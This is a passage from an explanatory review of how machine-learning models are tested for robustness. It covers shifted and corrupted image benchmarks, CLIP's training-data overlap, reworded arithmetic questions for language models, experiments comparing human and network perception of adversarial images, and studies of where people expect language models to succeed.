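| Best model, trained on a billion extra pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
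| Most accurate person on the original set | 97.3% | 96.5% |

No person's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point, which is within the sampling error, while all the models lost between 5 and 8 points. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person was over 99% accurate on both sets, while the best network scored 95% on the first and 89% on the second. People made more of their mistakes on animals, especially the 118 breeds of dog.

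The five people all co-wrote the study, and three of them had seen the test pictures at least six months earlier, while reviewing the labels. The other two had not, and their scores were just as steady. Scores from five highly trained people are poor evidence of how the public would do, but they are enough to show that a classifier can score equally well on both sets.

This finding is compatible with the correction by Engstrom and colleagues. A picture that crowd workers often fail to select may still be easy for someone who has studied the classes. The selection process would then explain how the harder pictures got into the new test, but not why they were harder only for models.

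ImageNet itself has since become a less useful benchmark. A 2022 follow-up, *When does dough become a bagel?*, reports that the best models reached about 97% accuracy when any valid label counted. Nearly half of their remaining answers marked wrong were in fact correct, though 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

### Pictures altered by a program

Collecting new photographs is slow, and nobody can say exactly how they differ from the old ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead used software to alter ImageNet's test pictures. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They include snow, fog, pixelation, JPEG compression, and several kinds of noise and blur. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions.

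Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures from all five of its terms, so it measures how much performance declines.

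A network can do better than AlexNet on one of the two scores and worse on the other. In an invented example, AlexNet has a clean error of 40% and errors of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% in fog, while a newer network has a clean error of 20% and errors of 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75%. The newer network's corruption error is 275/350, or 79%, which is an improvement on AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is (275 − 100)/(350 − 200), or 117%, because fog increases its error by more than it increases AlexNet's.

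In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, and an mCE of 76.7%, but its relative score was 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of progress had made networks more accurate without making them more robust to corruption. Some designs did better. DenseNet-121, for example, made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures, but its mCE was 73.4% and its relative score was 92.8%. Larger versions of the same designs were also more robust than smaller ones.

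The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although the definition weights them by how often they occur in the real world. Snow is more common in photos taken in Norway than in Egypt, and without the separate scores for each corruption, a camera owner in either country could learn little from a model's mCE about its accuracy on their own photos.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, needs no labels. It consists of short sequences in which a picture slides, tilts or brightens a little at a time, and the score is how often the model's prediction changes from one frame to the next. This score uses the prediction-change definition, but averages over the frames instead of letting an attacker choose the change. When the size of the picture changed gradually, one common network's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

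### Photographs that differ naturally

Real pictures also differ in ways that no program imitates well. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had crowd workers photograph objects against varied backgrounds, at odd rotations and from unusual viewpoints. Models were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that part of this drop has nothing to do with viewpoint. Many of the scenes are cluttered, and the test gave models the whole scene instead of the region containing the object, so a model could fail by naming something else in the picture. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that a substantial drop remains after allowing for such problems.

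Other collections change the style of the images. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-A instead contains ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Pictures selected because one model misclassifies them are also hard for similar models, but they quickly become easier as models change.

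### Effective and relative robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on a shifted test too, so a higher score there does not show that anyone has made it more robust. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects. They plot each ordinary model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₁, against its accuracy on the shifted test, acc₂, and fit a curve β through the points. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above the curve:

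ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model can rise above the curve just by getting worse on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare the treated model f′ with the model f that the developers started from. The relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

In an invented example, ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test get 70% on the shifted one, and those that score 72% get 60%. A developer trains one of the 80% models to resist noise, and its scores become 72% and 64%. Its effective robustness is 64 − 60 = +4 points, but its relative robustness is 64 − 70 = −6 points. The retrained model loses less accuracy under the shift than its standard score would predict, but the original is still more accurate on the shifted data. A useful method has to make both numbers positive.

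Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that developers had tried to make robust, and 30 trained on much more data. On ImageNetV2, the ordinary models lay almost exactly on the curve.

Robustness to artificial changes mostly did not carry over to natural ones. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to bounded perturbations. Recht and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary models.

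There were exceptions. Two of the tests use groups of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people, and score a model on its worst frame in each group. Adversarially trained networks had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on these tests, which makes sense because the differences between frames are small. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so they usually lost more from lower overall accuracy than they gained in stability. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model did well on both measures, with effective robustness of 22.7 points and relative robustness of 5.7.

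Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. One network trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points of effective robustness on the re-collected and similar tests, while another trained on 300 million pictures lost 0.2. On ImageNetV2, extra data at best reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. These models were less accurate but stayed on the same curve, so the quantity of data alone did not seem to change effective robustness.

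### Models trained on pictures from the web

CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, brought much larger gains. OpenAI's original version scored 42% on ImageNet-Sketch, far more than models trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy on ImageNet itself. However, CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the web, where sketches are common.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated that question using LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. About 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% that had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

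Researchers retrained CLIP on about 200 million pictures after removing the 8.3 million that were more similar to a test sketch than the closest picture in ImageNet's training set was. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% predicted by the trend for ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy. Near-copies of the test sketches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

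The filter had removed sketches of dogs that resembled those in the test, but had left many sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues later sorted the collection by style instead (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the pictures in a similarly filtered version of the training data, or about 12 million, were still renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

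A CLIP model trained only on 57 million natural pictures did markedly worse on renditions such as sketches. The researchers conclude that training on web-scale data creates only "the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of input. The two experiments are consistent, because CLIP does not need to have seen a similar sketch of a dog but benefits greatly from having seen other sketches.

If a test's style was in a model's training data, researchers learn much less from the score about how the model will cope with a change that nobody has thought of. But someone who wants to classify sketches can use CLIP without caring where its ability came from.

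Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for such models. The curve β comes from models trained on ImageNet, so the standard test resembles their training data. CLIP trained on web pictures alone scored 62.1% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ObjectNet. Adding ImageNet's training set raised its ImageNet accuracy to 68.7% and lowered its ObjectNet accuracy to 44.0%. By the formula, the model became less robust, although its accuracy on ObjectNet had hardly changed.

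A test is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set. ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. Outsiders can't tell whether a test is out-of-distribution for a model if its developer doesn't publish the training data.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C has the same problem, because a search of LAION easily turns up noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Their replacement uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. On a measure of the distance between datasets, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite the lower scores on LAION-C as evidence that it is further from the training data, but this evidence is weaker because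 a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Training a model on the distortions greatly improved its accuracy, from 45% to 81% on the mosaics, so the altered pictures still contained enough information to be classified.

Nineteen people classified the distorted pictures in a laboratory, choosing among 16 broad classes. The best of the 58 vision models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three, although people beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been well ahead on tests of this kind. The models also tended to misclassify different pictures than people did. On a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the models scored between 0 and 0.4 when compared with people.

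The LAION-C result does not overturn the finding of Shankar and colleagues that people, unlike models, coped with ImageNetV2. Participants in the LAION-C experiment saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, while those in the earlier study had weeks and a reference guide. Li and colleagues also chose distortions that are hard for people as well as models. Whether people or models do better depends partly on which changes the test includes.

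### Reworded questions for language models

The same approach works for language models. In 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues published *GSM-Symbolic*, which turns school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark into templates that a program fills with new names and numbers. All the models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

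Changing the numbers in a question changes the correct answer, but the template includes the calculation, so a program can compute the new answer. The test can therefore use the error-region definition without asking a person for the correct answer, which avoids a recurring difficulty in the work on images. The test also detects models that have memorised the published answers.

Padding a question with extra details is closer to altering a picture, because the tester assumes that the answer stays the same. Suppose Ana buys 30 eggs on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, four of them brown, and the question is how many eggs she bought. A model that answers 46 has subtracted the brown ones for no reason. The assumption is safe here, but if four of the eggs were broken, some people might be unsure whether to count them, so someone has to judge whether the added words are irrelevant.

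The 2024 results come from models that are now several generations old, so the size of those drops is no guide to current systems. The design remains useful because it produces many versions of the same question.

### What an average hides

Suppose that a model answers 50 versions of each of 100 questions and gets 98% of the 5,000 right. If the 100 wrong answers all come from two questions that the model gets wrong in every version, an attacker who can choose the version would succeed on 2% of the questions. If there is instead one wrong answer per question, the attacker would succeed on every question, even though the average accuracy is still 98%.

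Average accuracy over images does not determine accuracy in the worst case, and a benchmark like ImageNet-C samples far fewer versions of each picture than an attacker can search. Other researchers had already broken adversarial logit pairing, a defence against bounded perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless report that a network trained with it changed its answers 41% less often on sequences of ordinary small changes, such as slight blurring or tilting. The defence was useful against ordinary disturbances such as camera shake, but this average improvement gave no assurance against an attacker.

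## Experiments on what people see in adversarial images

Copying a photograph's label to an altered version is safe only if people would still see the same thing in it. Several teams have tested whether people do, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### Small changes that sway people's choices

In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues presented an experiment on how people classify altered photographs that they see only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports it again alongside new experiments. Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flickering random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered each colour value by up to 32 of 256 levels to make a group of ten networks favour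 the wrong one of the two classes. For comparison, they also added the same changes upside down, which preserves the size of a change but removes most of its effect on networks. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright changes than with the flipped ones.

The changes were four times the usual limit of 8 levels, and people had only two answers to choose from. A change that merely hid a dog's distinguishing features would also have produced more "cat" answers. When 50 other people classified cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made more errors with the upright changes (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hiding features may explain part of the original effect.

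Their new experiments had no time limit and used changes of only 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the copy that looked more like a given class. In the most informative version, the original photograph showed neither of the two target classes. For example, an attack might push one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants picked the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. A general preference for the sharper copy would lead to the same choice each time, so it cannot explain choices that match the target class for both questions.

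Averaged over the four sizes of change, people gave the answer the attack was designed to produce about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the smallest size, less than 1% of the brightness range, they did so 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the changes did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is very small but real, since it appeared for every class and grew with the size of the change.

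Altering the photographs also had little effect on the labels people gave. Participants who only had to classify single altered photographs made few errors, even at 16 levels. Someone may find one photograph of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still label both as omelettes. It is therefore safe to give altered photographs like these their original labels.

Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with the human check of CIFAR-10 pictures, in which people misread many pictures altered by at most 8 levels. Those pictures have 1/64 as many pixels as the ones Veerabadran and colleagues used, and the attack had targeted a robust network. The second difference may matter a great deal, because Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported in 2023 that images made by attacking robustly trained networks can strongly change what people see. If an attack can fool a robust network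 only by altering features that people also use, labels copied from the original pictures will become less reliable as networks become more robust.

People's choices also depended on the kind of network used to make the changes. In another experiment, 396 people compared copies of pictures changed by up to 16 levels using either convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first, or self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. They more often chose the self-attention copy as the one resembling the target class. The changes in those copies tended to follow the edges of objects, and the self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional ones did. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, although networks give those patterns far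 more weight.

### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out which wrong answer a network gave. About half of their eight experiments used "fooling images", patterns that seem meaningless but a network confidently labels as an object. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Each image stayed on the screen until the participant answered. In the first experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's label 74% of the time.

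A person could choose "bagel" for a golden blob by noticing that bagels are roughly the right colour. Zhou and Firestone ran a version in which the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel". In other versions, people chose among 48 labels or saw a different kind of adversarial image. One group heard nothing about a machine and had to say what each pattern was. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how networks misclassify images.

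Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this way of counting is a poor measure of how much people agree with networks. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this rule. They also calculate the average agreement from the original data.

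| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
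| Altered digits: choose among the nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, so Zhou and Firestone found a real effect. But none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the images. A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement. One that the network labelled "chain-link fence" looked like a chain-link fence to people too. For 21 of the 48 patterns, people did no better than chance.

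Dujmović and colleagues then showed that people's agreement with the network depends on which other labels are offered. They showed 200 people ten of the patterns, each with four possible labels. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked other labels that suited the pattern equally well, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve. The network had labelled it "volcano" with over 99% confidence when all 1,000 labels were available.

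In a further experiment, how often people agreed with the network depended on which pattern represented a class. People did much better than chance with the most convincing pattern for each class and worse than chance with the least convincing one, although the network was equally confident in both. With new static-like images that the team made, people were at chance on every one. Even with patterns that had fooled at least nine of ten networks, people agreed with the networks no more often than chance when the wrong labels were plausible.

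The two teams disagree more about what the results imply for human vision than about the results themselves. Dujmović and colleagues chose labels to make the task hard, so their 28.5% is no more a natural level of agreement than the original 74%. People and networks evidently respond to some of the same colours and textures, but people can rarely identify one particular object from them. Zhou and Firestone partly anticipate this by comparing the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog. People can say that a cloud resembles a dog without believing it is one, while an ordinary classifier has to pick a label.

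Neither team let participants answer that an image shows nothing on the list, so their experiments measure resemblance to a class rather than membership in it. This matters for a definition of robustness because the oracle can give that answer, and people probably would too for most of these patterns if they could. Borji's small test of altered photographs did include a "cannot tell" button.

### Whether "imperceptible" attacks go unnoticed

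Some attacks have no limit on pixel changes and instead recolour a picture or redraw parts of it. Their inventors often describe the results as imperceptible, usually without a proper test on people. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out to provide one. They define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions:

- The most common label that people give to the altered image x′ is the same as for the original x.
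- The model's answer on x′ differs from that label.
- People's average rating of how real the altered images look is within a set tolerance of their average rating for originals.

The second condition is the error-region definition, with the most common human answer as the oracle. The third concerns only whether people notice something is wrong.

Fazlija and colleagues tested the third condition on 346 people and six attacks. Three of the attacks recolour pictures, and three use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. All six targeted a network trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from a single attack, at their own pace, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers required evidence that the average ratings of real and altered photographs were within 0.2 points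 of each other, because a usual significance test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none.

People rated the images from all six attacks as much less natural than real photographs. The most convincing attack, AdvPP, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment. An attack's success against the network did not predict how natural its images looked. AdvPP fooled the network on only 8% of the photographs. Natural Color Fool, a recolouring attack, fooled it on 92%, but people rated its images −1.69 and real ones 1.03.

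Automatic measures of image quality could not replace human judgment. A combined score of eight measures ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its images the least convincing. The judgments of GPT-4o, an older model that can read images, were closer to people's on most attacks, but it detected only 29% of the AdvPP images.

These participants knew that some pictures were modified and were looking for signs of it, so someone with no reason to be suspicious might not notice an attack that fails this test. The attacks may also have needed heavier changes to fool the robust target than to fool an ordinary network. People rated only realism and did not name the object, so the study did not test the first condition. This matters most for an attack called ACA, which tends to produce a new image that only vaguely resembles the original.

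### Images chosen to make two models disagree

In most of these experiments, researchers altered an image to fool a model and then asked people about it. "Controversial stimuli" are instead designed to make two models disagree, so that people's answers show which model's judgements are closer to theirs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used this method in 2020 with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes. When they compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, people's answers tended to match the adversarially trained one's. When both networks were adversarially trained, people often could not recognise anything in the images. These unrecognisable images reveal a difference between the models and human vision, but they don't show where people and models place the boundary between one object and another.

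Reznik and colleagues avoided unrecognisable images by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs. Each search took two robust classifiers, f and g, and two classes, A and B, and looked for an image x that minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to class A. The sum is close to zero only if f is nearly certain of A and g is nearly certain of B. The eight classes ranged from lions and golden retrievers to race cars and container ships. With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, the team ended up with 1,008 images. All of them contained object-like forms, although some were ambiguous.

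The four classifiers were among the best available, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% on a sample of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 4/255. Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 images, so every image had ten judgements. For each image, participants chose, with no time limit, between the two classes the models had given and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

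Reznik and colleagues scored each model on images designed to make it disagree with another model. They also predicted each person's answer from the majority choice of the other nine people, and these predictions were right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

| Model | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The models did not agree with people more often on the clearest images. Where all ten people gave the same answer, the models agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. When a person said they were certain, the models gave the same answer 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among the other people matched about 93% of the time. A score that also accounted for confidence showed a weak relationship with human judgements for the two convolutional models, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L,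 and no clear relationship for the other two models.

The design of the test forces these classifiers' average score to be 50%, so that average doesn't show that they are no better than a coin toss. For every image, one model's label is A and the other's is B, and people must choose A or B, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of the two models. The two scores in a pair therefore always add up to 100%. Two models that each matched people on 99% of ordinary photographs would also average 50% here, because the test includes only images on which one of them is wrong.

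However, the scores could have been very unequal. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one of the four models, with as much inconsistency as real people show, that model scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images designed to test it. In the real experiment, people's choices split between 42% and 58% for every pair of models, with no statistically clear winner.

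The test is severe because it actively searches for a model's mistakes. A classifier could do well on a random sample of generated images and still make many confident errors on images outside that sample. Here, an optimiser tries thousands of images to find one that two models classify differently with equal confidence. A model does well only if its rival is the one that is wrong on nearly every such image. The result shows that each of the four models makes confident mistakes on images that people classify consistently, but not how common such images are.

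To get a less severe measure, Reznik and colleagues scored each model on the images made from pairs of the other three. Agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They then tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that weren't used to make the images. Agreement for these averaged 67.3%, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%.

The fairest comparison is with agreement between two people, because a majority vote cancels out individual quirks. Two people agreed on an image 81.3% of the time, 14 percentage points more often than a model and a person did. Two of the 17 models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time. Much of the error on the first test was therefore specific to the model under attack, but a substantial gap remained for models that nobody had targeted.

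Across the 17 models, agreement with people had no clear relationship with accuracy on clean or attacked photographs, although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. All of them were adversarially trained, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brings models closer to people than ordinary training does. Earlier results from Golan and colleagues suggest that it does. Reznik and colleagues claim only that robustness to bounded perturbations does not guarantee human-like categories. Their images lie far outside the small regions around photographs that adversarial training covers, so the disagreements do not mean that the training failed to make the models robust within those regions.

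The comparison also favours people because an optimiser can query a classifier thousands of times to find its peculiar weaknesses, but nobody can do this to an individual person. Individuals might have similar blind spots that no experiment has found. This matters less for setting a standard, since the oracle is the agreed judgement of many people, and one person's blind spots would mostly be outvoted.

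### Measuring how much a model accepts as a cat

Tests like this need thousands of human judgements. Salvatore and colleagues propose a measure that a computer can calculate by itself. They consider the set of all images to which a network assigns a class c with more than 90% probability,

M(c) = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

and estimate how many dimensions it has. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample from it, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the probability of the class until it passes 90%. They then calculate how the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along independent directions, the main estimate of the dimension is

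d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Images that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a dimension of 10. If the variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in a second, the dimension is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in the first direction.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension explains why small attacks work. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills so much of the space of possible images that any image lies close to it. They calculate this for an idealised ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. The squared distance between two random images is about 512.

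In a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, as the theory predicts. The dimension fell from about 3,060 for an ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, while photographs of a single class have a dimension of about 10. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy, whose classes had dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, looked like noise. In samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could make out a horse, a dog and a deer, from classes with dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. Training on captioned pictures did not solve the problem, since CLIP's sets for a string of random letters and for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same number of dimensions, more than 135,000 out of 150,528.

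By this measure, a network improves as the dimension of each class falls towards that of photographs. Unlike robust accuracy, the dimension also reflects how a network treats images far from any photograph, including many that the oracle would call garbage. Salvatore and colleagues think a low dimension is probably necessary for robustness, but not sufficient. A network that was confident only about near-copies of a few training pictures would be useless despite having a very low dimension.

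The measurements have other weaknesses. Robust networks tend to be less confident, typically assigning probabilities of 60% to 70% on the test pictures they get right, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. The 90% threshold is therefore stricter for a robust network, which could account for some of the drop in dimension. The search also starts from noise and stops at the threshold, so a network that accepts images very close to noise will produce samples that vary in the way noise does. The human figure comes from photographs, and no people were tested. People also recognise cats in drawings, in fog and under scattered specks, so the images they would call a cat are more varied than any collection of cat photographs. The gap between 250 and 10 therefore probably overstates the difference between the best networks and people, though it is hard to see how people could accept the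 noise images that ordinary networks label as cats.

### Grading images by how hard people find them

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use people to decide how unusual an image is. The machine learning definition of an out-of-distribution input depends on a model's training data, and people have no comparable dataset. Settings such as the strength of a blur or the amount of noise cannot be compared with one another either. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with this by dividing each model's errors by AlexNet's, which makes one old network the yardstick. Xu and colleagues instead measure how far a distortion lowers human accuracy:

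Δ = (L_distorted − L_undistorted) / s.

L is the average over participants of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is a person's accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of the same quantity on undistorted images. If people were 95% accurate on ordinary pictures and 80% accurate in fog, and s were 0.5, the score for fog would be (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −3.1. A blur that also lowered accuracy to 80% would get the same score, however different it looked.

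They applied the formula to an existing set of human answers, with 16 object classes and 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Only four people had judged each combination, so individual scores are rough. The scores fell into four groups:

- **Reference:** people do about as well as on undistorted pictures.
- **Near:** accuracy is moderately lower.
- **Far:** accuracy is much lower but still above chance.
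- **Extreme:** people are guessing.

Xu and colleagues leave out the extreme group when they compare models with people, because observers who are guessing share no meaningful pattern of errors. For the near and far groups, they measure whether a model fails on the same images as people and whether it gives the same wrong answers. They divide the result by the agreement between two people on the same images, so a model that matched people as closely as they match each other would score 1.

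Models trained on both pictures and text matched people best overall, but no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did on near images, and less on far ones. A single average over all distortions would have hidden this reversal.

On this scale, a model improves as its ratio rises towards 1 on both near and far images. Higher accuracy alone would not count as improvement, and a model that beat people on blurred pictures could even score worse if its remaining errors were unlike theirs. This measure suits someone who wants a model to fail in predictable ways, but Goodfellow's objection to treating human perception as the truth fully applies to it. When the original photograph determines the correct answer, a model that makes fewer mistakes than people is better, whether or not it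 makes the same ones.

The scale has not yet been tried on adversarial images. Images with a standard bounded perturbation would probably fall in the reference group, since people hardly notice the change, so a model that failed on them would be failing on easy images. The images that Reznik and colleagues generated are harder to place, because the score depends on human accuracy, which requires a correct label from an undistorted original, and these images have no original. Researchers can only measure how much people agree about them.

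## Experiments on where people expect a model to succeed

Experiments on perception measure what answer a person would give to an input. But people also choose which inputs to give a model, based on where they guess it will succeed. A model can therefore be judged both by whether it gives the answers people would give and by whether it succeeds on the tasks where they would trust it. A new model can improve on the first standard and get worse on the second if it answers more questions correctly than the old one but makes its remaining mistakes where nobody thinks to check.

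### How people generalize from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these guesses. An ordinary benchmark fixes its questions in advance and reports

Σ p(x) · t(x),

where p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), which is how often people would choose to give question x to model f. The score then depends on the model in two ways, through its answers and through the questions that people trust it with.

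They assume people base this trust on a few earlier answers. Their human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered another question, x′.

An online survey measured the function using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer question x correctly. They then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question, x′, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements.

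People did not change their estimate at all for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. They don't treat a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, as evidence about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. The final version predicted people's reactions to 492 new pairs. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, it identified which was which 81% of the time. A simple formula that used only whether the model had answered x′ correctly did so 60% of the time. People's generalizations are therefore fairly consistent and depend on what the questions are about.

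BERT's predictions also suggest that people respond more to mistakes than to successes. The average predicted chance that people would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In some of the examples, a right answer to an easy question hardly changed people's expectations for a hard one, but a wrong answer made them much less confident in the model.

Predicting from one answer whether the next will be right is more reliable when the answers come from a person than when they come from a language model. In a smaller experiment with chemistry and logic questions, participants judged answers from both without knowing the source of each. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. Someone who knows what Hume thought morality was based on can usually also tell which of two short stories describes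 a wrong act. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered the question about Hume correctly but got the stories wrong.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for language models. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

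### Why a more capable model can do worse

Here is an example with invented numbers. An accountant has 100 questions and a choice of two models.

| Type of question | Number | Model A gets right | Model B gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Simple tax questions | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Hard tax questions | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The accountant tries each model on one hard tax question. Model A fails, so the accountant gives it only the sums, and it gets all 50 right. Model B succeeds, so the accountant assumes it can also handle the simple tax questions and gives it everything. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

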